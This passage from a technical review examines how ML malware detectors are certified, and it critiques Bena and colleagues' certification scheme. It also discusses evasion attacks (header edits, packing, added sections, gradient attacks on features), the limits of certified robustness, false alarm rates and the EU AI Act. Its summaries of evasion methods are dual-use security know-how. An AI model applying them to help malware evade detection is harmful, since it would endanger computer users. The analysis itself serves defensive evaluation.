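The benign recordings also came from repeated runs of programs on one virtual machine, so the same programs probably appear in both training and test data. Each run involved one chosen program, whereas a real computer might be running a browser, a video call and a backup when malware starts. Two earlier detectors used more detailed measurements, taken from individual processes, and had accuracies of about 93% and 97%. The lightweight detector's better result may be partly due to an easier test.

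Its false positive rate, using the corrected count, is about 0.23% per one-minute recording. If it checked a computer every minute and ordinary use resembled the test data, it would raise about three false alarms per computer per day. A company with 1,000 computers left on all day would get more than 3,000 false alarms a day.

### How a property becomes a certificate

Assessors have certified conventional software against written criteria since the 1980s. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) proposes that an independent body such as TÜV AUSTRIA play a similar role for machine learning.

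Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, argue that testing the finished software is not enough for machine learning, because a model's behaviour also depends on its training. Their scheme has three dimensions: the data, the training process and the finished model. For each dimension that matters to a property, a certification authority writes a certification model with four parts:

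1. the property, such as robustness to evasion attacks
2. the target, such as the training set or the trained detector
3. the evidence to collect and how to collect it
4. the rule for deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

An accredited laboratory then collects the evidence. The certificate includes the evidence and refers to the certification model, so a buyer can see what the award is based on.

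In the 2024 study, Bena and colleagues awarded a certificate if the detector passed in at least one dimension. They set the following requirements.

| Property | Dimension | Evidence | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Model | Results on a test set | Accuracy or AUC of at least 0.96 |
| Privacy | Data | Inputs and permissions | Score of at most 2 |
| Robustness | Process | Training settings | Attack examples labelled as malware make up at least 0.01% of the training set |
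| Robustness | Model, if an attacker can alter its input | Results of a chosen attack | At most 10% of altered malware evades detection |
| Robustness | Model, if its input is hard to alter | Type of input | Altering the input requires complete access to the victim's computer |

The accuracy requirement is loose for a malware detector. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, a detector could wrongly flag 8% of the benign ones and still be 96% accurate. If 96% of the test files were benign, a detector that never flagged anything would pass.

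The privacy score adds up points for each kind of data the detector reads. System-level data gets one point and process-level data gets two, with an extra point if collecting the data requires administrator permissions. The score is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy, and it does not account for how long a vendor keeps the data or whether the data leaves the computer.

The robustness requirements do not involve a certified radius. The attack test measures only how often one attack succeeds on a sample of files.

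The 0.01% requirement is especially weak because seven attack examples would satisfy it for the lightweight detector's 64,871 training recordings. A detector needs to pass in only one dimension, so one trained on those seven examples would earn a robustness certificate even if every attack on the finished model succeeded.

### Results for three detectors

Bena and colleagues compared their detector with MalConv and a hybrid detector designed by Rosenberg and colleagues. The hybrid reads text strings in the program file and sequences of 140 system calls. The results for MalConv and the hybrid come from earlier publications.

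| Detector | Accuracy evidence | Privacy score | Robustness evidence | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | AUC 99.8% | 1 | 52 of 60 altered files evaded it (87%) | Accuracy, privacy |
| Hybrid | Accuracy 96.94% | 4 | 82% of altered samples evaded it | Accuracy |
| Lightweight | Accuracy 99.75% | 1 | Inspection of its input | All three |

MalConv and the lightweight detector get the same privacy score, even though MalConv reads the contents of programs, which may include passwords, and the lightweight detector reads only six totals. The scoring rule covers only system-level and process-level data, and Bena and colleagues do not explain why a program file counts as one point.

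They also report that none of 24 earlier detectors supports privacy, but they count a property as unsupported when a detector's designers did not discuss it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that these detectors would fail the privacy test. Thirteen of them are static detectors, which would presumably score 1 and pass if they read only the program file, as MalConv does.

Bena and colleagues suggest from the three results that preparing data well improves detection more than collecting more of it. This comparison is weak evidence because the detectors were trained and tested on different data. The hybrid detector's results give a better idea of how less monitoring affects detection.

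| Data the hybrid reads | Accuracy | Privacy score | Meets both requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program file and system calls | 96.94% | 4 | No, fails privacy |
| Program file only | 96.19% | 1 | Yes |
| System calls only | 92.48% | 3 | No, fails both |

Removing system calls from the hybrid would reduce its accuracy by only 0.75 percentage points and qualify it for a privacy certificate. That looks worthwhile on this test, though system calls might matter more for malware that hides its contents through packing.

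### How the lightweight detector earned its robustness certificate

The robustness assessment went as follows:

1. Bena and colleagues defined the property as input-dependent robustness, which means that an attacker would find it extremely difficult to alter the detector's input.
2. They inspected the training process. It included no attack examples, so the detector failed this dimension.
3. They inspected the model's input. They concluded that altering it would require complete control of the victim's computer, so the detector passed this dimension.
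4. They combined the two results. One pass was enough, so they awarded the certificate.

The paper's results table swaps the results of steps 2 and 3, listing the training process as a pass and the model as a fail. This is probably a printing error, and the scheme would issue the certificate either way.

The conclusion in step 3 is doubtful, because malware can change the system totals through its own behaviour. For example, ransomware could encrypt files more slowly or wait before starting. Bena and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could modify the malware to do this, but call it challenging. They may be right, since the attacker can't control what other programs are doing, and slower malware does less damage before someone notices it. But they require that complete access be the only way to alter the input, and an alternative that is merely difficult still violates that requirement.

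In *certified malware detection*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues also attacked the detector by changing its recorded numbers directly. They scaled each number to between 0 and 1 and used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every number by up to a set limit in the direction that most increases the model's error. At limits of 0.09, 0.1 and 0.2, all 100 malicious recordings they tried passed as benign. On the study's code page, they call the model "highly vulnerable" to this attack but note that it may be harder to carry out in practice.

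This result limits any robustness certificate the detector could have. Shifting 60 numbers by up to 0.09 each moves a recording by at most 0.09 × √60, or about 0.70, in Euclidean distance, so no valid certified radius for those 100 recordings could be larger than that. The result does not show whether working malware could produce the altered numbers. To find out, someone would have to modify real malware, run it again and record the new totals.

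The same detector had failed a robustness assessment in 2023. Anisetti and colleagues found no poisoned samples in its training set, so it passed the data dimension. It failed the process dimension because its training used neither randomised smoothing nor attack examples. It also failed the model dimension because it caught none of the altered malware samples, and it needed to catch more than 95% to pass. The researchers concluded that it was not robust enough to operate where attackers are active.

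The outcome was the opposite in 2024 because the assessment defined robustness differently, not because a defence had been added. The rule for combining dimensions matters as much as the definition. If a pass in one dimension had been enough in 2023, the detector would have been certified as robust because its training set was clean, even though it missed every altered sample. If the 2024 assessment had required a pass in both dimensions, the detector would have failed.

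Bena and colleagues wrote the requirements, carried out the assessment and built the only detector that met all the requirements. Their scheme calls for an independent authority to write the requirements and an accredited laboratory to carry out the assessment, so the study demonstrates the procedure without the required independence.

### The choice of attack

Even when an assessor runs a real attack, the result depends heavily on which attack they choose. Ordinary MalConv failed the 2024 test because changes to the old DOS header fooled it on 87% of files. But the DOS header attack that Huang and colleagues used never succeeded against their ordinary MalConv, which was 98.9% accurate. If that attack had been the test, their undefended MalConv would have earned all three certificates.

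Saha and colleagues' eight-window detector could likewise pass or fail, depending on the attack. Appending optimised bytes let 7% of files evade it, which is within the 10% limit, but extending the DOS header let 78% evade it. Anisetti and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that the definition of robustness must specify how the assessor creates the altered samples. That makes the certificate's meaning clear, but it doesn't provide evidence about other attacks.

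A small sample adds uncertainty. If 6 of 60 altered files evade a detector, the detector just meets the 10% limit, but at 95% confidence the same attack could succeed on up to about 19% of similar files.

An assessor could reduce the dependence on particular attacks by accepting robustness certificates as evidence. For example, the assessor could require a certified accuracy of at least 90% at a radius of 128 bytes. Huang and colleagues' deletion method would pass on the Sleipnir2 dataset, with 91%. The assessor would still need to decide whether 128 bytes is enough. Bena and colleagues' scheme allows mathematical proofs, although they didn't use any in this study.

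### Checking the system around the model

An assurance assessment can cover parts of a detector that a robustness proof leaves out. The proof takes the trained model as given, so it does not establish whether someone poisoned the training data or whether the vendor shipped the model that the laboratory tested.

The 2024 study illustrates the last problem. For the attack on recorded numbers, Bena and colleagues retrained the detector following the original instructions. Their accuracy figures match the original ones to four decimal places, so those figures may come from the original network while the attack results come from the retrained one. The two networks probably behave similarly, but an assessor should collect all the evidence from one network.

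The tool in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) runs alongside a training program and records a cryptographic hash of the data and the finished weights. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes, so an assessor can use it to check that two copies are identical. The tool also records the software libraries used and details of the computer. These records would help an assessor trace what happened during training, but an assessor can't tell from a hash whether the training data was representative or had been poisoned before training began.

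For privacy, an assessor could inspect permissions and network traffic to see what a detector collects and where it sends it. The 2023 scheme would also test whether an attacker can recover information about the training data. Anisetti and colleagues suggest that returning only a label, with no score, prevents membership inference. An assessor should test this, since Jin and colleagues' model inversion attack reconstructed faces from labels alone.

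A training-data test would matter little for the lightweight detector as published, because its recordings came from a laboratory machine. It would matter more if a vendor retrained the detector on customers' recordings, because those could reveal when people use their computers.

### Whether the EU AI Act requires this

Bena and colleagues present their detector as a response to the EU's AI Act, which they describe as requiring AI systems to be robust, secure, privacy-preserving and certified. In their more detailed, narrower account, high-risk systems must undergo a conformity assessment covering requirements such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while developers of minimal-risk systems may choose to meet those requirements. They do not argue that a malware detector is high-risk.

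Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, most malware detectors are probably not high-risk systems, and Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity only of high-risk systems. Safety components of critical infrastructure are high-risk, but under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A detector could still face other duties if it forms part of a regulated product. The Act also lets developers of many high-risk systems assess conformity themselves, so it does not generally require a certificate from an independent body.

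The Act originally set most high-risk duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so developers of high-risk systems should check the dates now in force. These duties don't apply to an ordinary malware detector outside the high-risk category, so a postponement would not affect it.

The legal case for limiting data collection is stronger, but it comes from the General Data Protection Regulation. Bena and colleagues base their definition of privacy on Articles 5 and 25, which require data minimisation and data protection by design. These duties apply whenever a detector processes personal data, whatever its risk category under the AI Act.

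### Follow-up work

None of the later papers that Bena lists up to December 2025 mentions malware detection in its title. The research group has instead worked on certification more generally. *New Paper Accepted* (Bena, 2025) describes a catalogue of the checks an assessor should carry out for each property at each stage of an AI system's life. A fixed catalogue could make it harder for the definition of robustness to change between assessments, as it did for the lightweight detector.

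Retraining also changes a detector after certification. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with experts in industry and academia to identify eight implications of such changes that threaten the reliability of assessments, including doubts about whether earlier results remain valid. For a detector retrained every two weeks, an assessor would have to repeat at least the accuracy and attack tests on each version, or certify a retraining procedure that includes those tests.

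*A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to applications built on language models and tests it on one that assesses the security of cloud systems. The paper notes that assessors often can't inspect a commercial model's training data or training process. An assessor of a commercial malware detector could face the same obstacle and have evidence about only the finished model.

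## Where the guarantees stop in use

Attackers can make changes that exceed the certified limit, and a certificate's theorem covers only one part of an antivirus product. The problems below therefore arise even with a sound proof, which Giri and colleagues' feature radius lacks.

### Attacks larger than the certified limit

Huang and colleagues measured how many bytes five attacks changed in 500 malicious files. The table compares each attack's median change with their median certified radius of 137 bytes. The last column shows how little of a one-million-byte program each copy could keep after random deletion if a majority vote had to certify the attack's median change.

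| Attack | Median change (bytes) | Multiple of 137 bytes | Bytes left in each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit header fields (HField) | 17 | 0.1 | 40,000 |
| Edit the old DOS header (HDOS) | 58 | 0.4 | 12,000 |
| Move code (Disp) | 17,200 | 126 | 40 |
| Overwrite unused bytes (Slack) | 34,700 | 253 | 20 |
| Add benign sections (GAMMA) | 2,100,000 | 15,000 | fewer than 1 |

A typical certificate covers the two header attacks, which hardly ever fooled the undefended detector in these tests. Its radius is far too small to cover the other three attacks, which often succeeded. It still has some value, because header edits did fool other versions of MalConv.

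Packing can change even more of a file. If it compresses a program from 300,000 bytes to 120,000, the edit distance is at least 180,000, because each edit changes the length by at most one byte. Packing also changes nearly every chunk, so a chunk-voting certificate doesn't cover it either. Rebuilding a program from source code with a different compiler can alter instructions and addresses throughout the file. Even moving a 1,000-byte block unchanged can count as 2,000 edits (1,000 deletions and 1,000 insertions).

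Demetrio's *Pick Two* describes how, in 2019, researchers got malware past Cylance's commercial detector by adding material from the video game Rocket League. Cylance responded with an update.

Huang and colleagues argue that edit distance is a reasonable measure of an attacker's effort because many attacks refine a file through repeated small edits, so more edits mean more work. This doesn't apply to packing, which changes the whole file in one step. Gibert and colleagues reply that chunk voting at least forces attackers to add a lot of content, whereas a few hundred bytes can fool an undefended detector. That is an improvement, but having to add content is only a small obstacle if a large file arouses no suspicion.

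### Certificates for wrong verdicts

A certificate guarantees that a verdict will stay the same, whether or not it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that a classifier returning the same answer for every input can certify everything and still be useless. A malware detector that called every file benign would have an unlimited certified radius, and on a test set with 99% benign files its certified accuracy would be 99% at every radius.

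Real detectors can also certify wrong verdicts. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, Huang and colleagues' detector missed 6.8% of malicious test files, or about 470 of 6,905, and the theorem does not prevent those files from being certified as benign. If an attacker evades the detector by changing 17,200 bytes, the resulting file's benign verdict could likewise be certified against another 137 edits.

A vendor can reduce this problem by relying only on certificates for malicious verdicts. Lowering the vote threshold also helps because it shrinks the certified radius of files labelled benign. But a harmless program that the detector wrongly flags may then stay flagged after its developer makes small changes, so the vendor still needs a way to record exceptions.

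### False alarms at a million files a day

If a detector scans a million benign files a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms and a rate of 1% produces 10,000. Checking 10,000 alarms at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours of work a day. If 1,000 malicious files also arrive each day and the detector catches 94% of them, fewer than 9% of its alarms would be correct at the 1% rate and about half at the 0.1% rate. A million files a day is realistic for a large vendor, since Demetrio reports that VirusTotal alone receives about 2.5 million samples a week.

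*Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (Patel, Lu and colleagues, 2023) explains that vendors care about changes of 0.1% because they deploy detectors to hundreds of millions of machines. If 100 million machines each scan one unfamiliar harmless program, raising the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points causes 100,000 more false alarms.

Academic test sets are often too small to measure such a change. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% on Sleipnir2's 6,999 benign test files means seven false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.04% to 0.21%.

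The papers on certified defences give limited evidence about low false positive rates:

- Huang and colleagues fix the rate at 0.5%, which would mean 5,000 false alarms a day. For their certificate experiments they set the threshold using the test files themselves, so the rate on new files could be different.
- Giri and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall. Their figures imply that the smoothed detector wrongly flagged about 0.25% of unaltered benign files, or 2,500 a day.
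- Gibert and colleagues report accuracy and AUC. Their 512-byte chunk detector caught 96.8% of a 500-file malware sample and was 96.06% accurate overall. If the test set was about half malware, this implies a false positive rate of nearly 5%, or almost 50,000 false alarms a day. The same calculation gives about 0.3% for undefended MalConv, though the sample is too small to establish either rate precisely.

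None of these papers reports certified accuracy at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and their results can't show how much malware the detectors would catch at that rate.

A small drop in accuracy can also mean a large increase in missed malware. On Sleipnir2, deletion at 99.5% reduced clean accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. The false positive rate stayed fixed, so nearly all the loss was missed malware, which rose from 1.8% to 6.8%. Saha and colleagues criticise earlier defences for losing too much accuracy or stopping only particular attacks, but their own 24-window detector lost more than 8 points.

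### New malware families

A certificate can't make a detector recognise a malware family it never learned. Researchers can use EMBER2024 to test this separately from evasion attacks. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12, where it caught 94.48% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. Its scores suggest that it stayed accurate through a few weeks of change.

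The detector did worse on 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data. Its precision-recall score was 0.90, compared with 0.997 on the full test set. Some of that drop occurred because malware was rarer in the harder test, which had 303,000 benign files.

The 6,315 files that antivirus products initially missed were even harder to detect. AUC, which doesn't depend on how rare malware is, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.954 on these files. This means the chance that the detector rated a random benign file as more suspicious than a random malicious one rose from 0.3% to 4.6%. Joyce and colleagues collected these files throughout the 64 weeks, so the result reflects how evasive the files are more than how new they are.

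A detector can have high average accuracy and still fail on small malware families. Twelve of the 6,787 families in EMBER2024 account for 34% of its malicious training and test files, while 3,124 families have five files or fewer.

Patel and colleagues looked for malware families that are hard for a detector to recognise when it has been trained only on other families. They trained a detector on each of 184 families in turn and measured how much of every other family it caught. They used the results to build training and test sets with no families in common, at three levels of difficulty.

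| Detector | Ordinary test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on EMBER features | 99.6% | 99.1% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| MalConv | 91.1% | 85.9% | 63.8% | 44.7% |

Patel and colleagues describe these figures as accuracy, but 44.7% is worse than guessing on a balanced test, so the figures may be the share of malware caught. The hard sets also exaggerate the usual effect of a new family, because the researchers chose them for their difficulty. Even so, the drop for MalConv matters because most certificates for raw bytes use it as the base classifier.

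The certified-defence papers mostly don't test for this problem. Huang and colleagues and Giri and colleagues split their files at random, so the same families can appear in training and testing. Gibert and colleagues trained on older files and tested on newer ones, which is more realistic, but they don't report certified accuracy separately for new families. Older datasets can also make a defence look better than it is. CrowdStrike (2025), a security company that helped build the newer EMBER2024 dataset, calls the original EMBER too easy in its blog post *EMBER2024: Advancing the Training of Cybersecurity ML Models Against Evasive Malware*. The first benchmark detector for the original already had an AUC of 0.999.

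Vendors can respond to new malware families by retraining. But a certificate applies to one trained detector, so the vendor has to calculate new certificates after each update.

### Failures outside the model

Before a feature-based detector can classify a file, other software has to parse it. Demetrio warns that both malware and legitimate programs can crash the parser. If parsing failed for one file in 1,000, a product scanning a million files a day would have no normal verdict for 1,000 of them. Blocking them all could double the false alarms of a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and allowing them would give attackers a way around the detector. Joyce and colleagues' newer feature extractor handles some failures by using only the features that need no parsing, which fill 696 of its 2,568 positions. It also records parsing errors as features, since packed malware often causes them.

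A certificate on features may no longer apply after an ordinary update to the software that extracts them. The 2018 EMBER features, for example, require version 0.9.0 of the LIEF parsing library, and CrowdStrike cautions that newer versions may produce different values for the same file. Detectors that read raw bytes avoid this dependency, although Gibert and colleagues' certificate for inserted content still requires the software to locate the file's sections correctly.

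Huang and colleagues' detector reads only the first 2,097,152 bytes of a file, so inserting bytes near the start can push others past this limit. The general deletion certificate still holds because r edits of any kind remove at most r of the original bytes from the truncated file, and the proof already allows for that. The larger radii for attackers who only insert or only delete bytes may no longer hold, because an insertion can also push a byte past the cutoff and a deletion can also bring one in.

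The greater danger is in the part of a file that the detector never reads. If it labels a five-megabyte program benign, an attacker could replace almost all of the last three megabytes with malicious code, and the label would be guaranteed not to change. EMBER2024 includes files of up to 100 megabytes, so the detector would read only about 2% of the largest ones. Gibert and colleagues avoided truncation by excluding programs larger than one megabyte, but this removed 43% of the BODMAS dataset.

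Theorems also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A neural network adds thousands of numbers, and two processors may add them in different orders, so a copy whose score is almost exactly at the threshold could get different verdicts on two machines. This probably matters little for a majority vote, unless many copies are that close to the threshold.

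Rounding can cause more trouble in software that generates random noise. Cullen and colleagues note that researchers working on practical differential privacy found rounding problems missing from earlier theory, and that others have developed floating-point attacks. Cullen and colleagues recommend following the example of OpenDP, an open-source privacy project whose developers check both the code and the proofs.

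Antivirus products also combine the model with other components, such as lists of known safe and known malicious files. If malware gets onto the safe list, the product may never run the certified detector on it. However, the list of malicious files may catch malware the detector misses.

### The cost of repeated runs

The table estimates how many processors a vendor would need to scan a million files a day, if each ran nonstop. The first four rows use Gibert and colleagues' timings on an ordinary processor, for files of up to one megabyte. The last two use Huang and colleagues' timings on graphics processors.

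| Method | Model runs per file | Seconds per file | Processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 1 | 0.013 | 1 |
| 512-byte chunks | 1 per chunk | 0.054 | 1 |
| Random deletion, 20 copies | 20 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Random deletion, 100 copies | 100 | 1.42 | 17 |
| Deletion certificate, Sleipnir2 | 5,000 | 17 | 195 |
| Deletion certificate, VTFeed | 5,000 | 65 | 750 |

Better code would probably reduce the last two figures. Cullen and colleagues point out that the runs are independent and can be spread over any number of processors. Spreading them shortens the wait for a verdict but doesn't reduce the total computation.

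Using fewer copies saves much more. Gibert and colleagues cut the number from 100 to 20, which reduced MalConv's AUC only from 98.28% to 98.17%. The certified radius shrinks proportionally less than the number of copies. With a deletion rate of 99.5% and 95% confidence, it is 137 bytes for 4,000 unanimous copies, 126 for 100, and 89 for 20. A single disagreement matters more in a smaller sample, and if one of the 20 copies disagrees, the radius falls to 66 bytes.

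A vendor also doesn't have to calculate a certificate for every file. The smoothed classifier resists small edits even if nobody calculates the radius for a file, so the product could run only the vote while the vendor calculates certificates for a daily sample. If the product voted over 100 copies, the true vote share would have to stay at about 0.66 or above to keep the chance of a wrong result below one in 1,000. For a file with a vote share of 0.99 before any edits, that reduces the protected radius from 134 bytes to 79.

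A vendor could also run a fast detector first and send only doubtful files to the smoothed one. Massidda and colleagues sent 6.7% of files to a sandbox. If the same share were doubtful here, certifying them at 17 seconds each would take 13 graphics processors instead of 195. But the guarantee wouldn't cover the fast detector. An attacker could fool it into confidently labelling a malicious file benign, and the file would never reach the smoothed detector. To keep the guarantee for malware, the vendor would have to send every file that the fast detector labels benign to the smoothed one. Since most files are benign, this would save very little computation.

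### Whether certificates improve security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A certificate limits how far an input must change before the verdict can change. It doesn't establish that the verdict is correct.
2. Researchers know the true labels of their test data, but the operator of a deployed model does not.
3. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, so a certificate doesn't show that an input is clean.
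4. A certificate covers changes measured in one particular way, and an attacker can make changes that are small by another measure.
5. Someone who can see the certificates learns where an attack cannot succeed and can search elsewhere.
6. People who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections.

Small changes to many EMBER features can add up to more than a Euclidean radius covers. Even a valid radius of 0.30 would not cover a change of 0.007 to each of the 2,381 features, because together those changes have a Euclidean length of 0.34.

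Because of the problems with labels and altered inputs, nobody should use a certificate to decide whether a file is safe, but a certificate can still prevent attacks. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the malware in a representative test set and certifies those verdicts at 128 bytes. It should keep catching about 90% of similar malware, even if attackers make the best possible edits of up to 128 bytes. A test against known attacks can't establish this minimum detection rate. The vendor doesn't need to know in advance which files are malicious.

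Cullen and colleagues recommend showing the certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, which would address the concern about helping attackers. This would be less effective for antivirus software installed on customers' computers, because an attacker with a copy of the detector could calculate the certificates. The certificates may not help attackers much anyway, since one who plans to change 17,200 bytes gains little from learning that 137 are not enough.

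Cullen and colleagues accept that even a limited certificate can improve security, but they think complacency is likely to outweigh the benefit. They support this prediction about human behavior by comparison with differential privacy, where companies may advertise guarantees that do little for users. They cite no study of security teams that use certified models. The risk seems real, but a vendor could reduce it by stating the limit, for example "up to 128 edited bytes", instead of calling the detector certified.

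They also consider whether certificate sizes could be used to rank inputs by risk. Altered inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they lie closer to the point where the verdict changes, but no theorem guarantees this. They think a missing certificate is the only reliable signal for an operator. Huang and colleagues' detector abstained on 0.2% of Sleipnir2 files at a deletion rate of 99.5% and on 0.8% of VTFeed files at 99%. At those rates, an operator scanning a million files a day would have 2,000 to 8,000 to inspect more closely.

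Certificates also help compare detectors, because a weak choice of attack can't inflate the results. The comparison is fair only if the detectors are tested on the same files, against the same kind of change and at the same false positive rate. Even then, a lower certified accuracy may come from a less precise proof rather than a weaker detector. Cullen and colleagues suggest learning from VNN-COMP, a competition for neural-network verification tools that provides shared code and prescribes the computing environment. The competition does not yet cover randomised smoothing, the method behind the deletion certificate.
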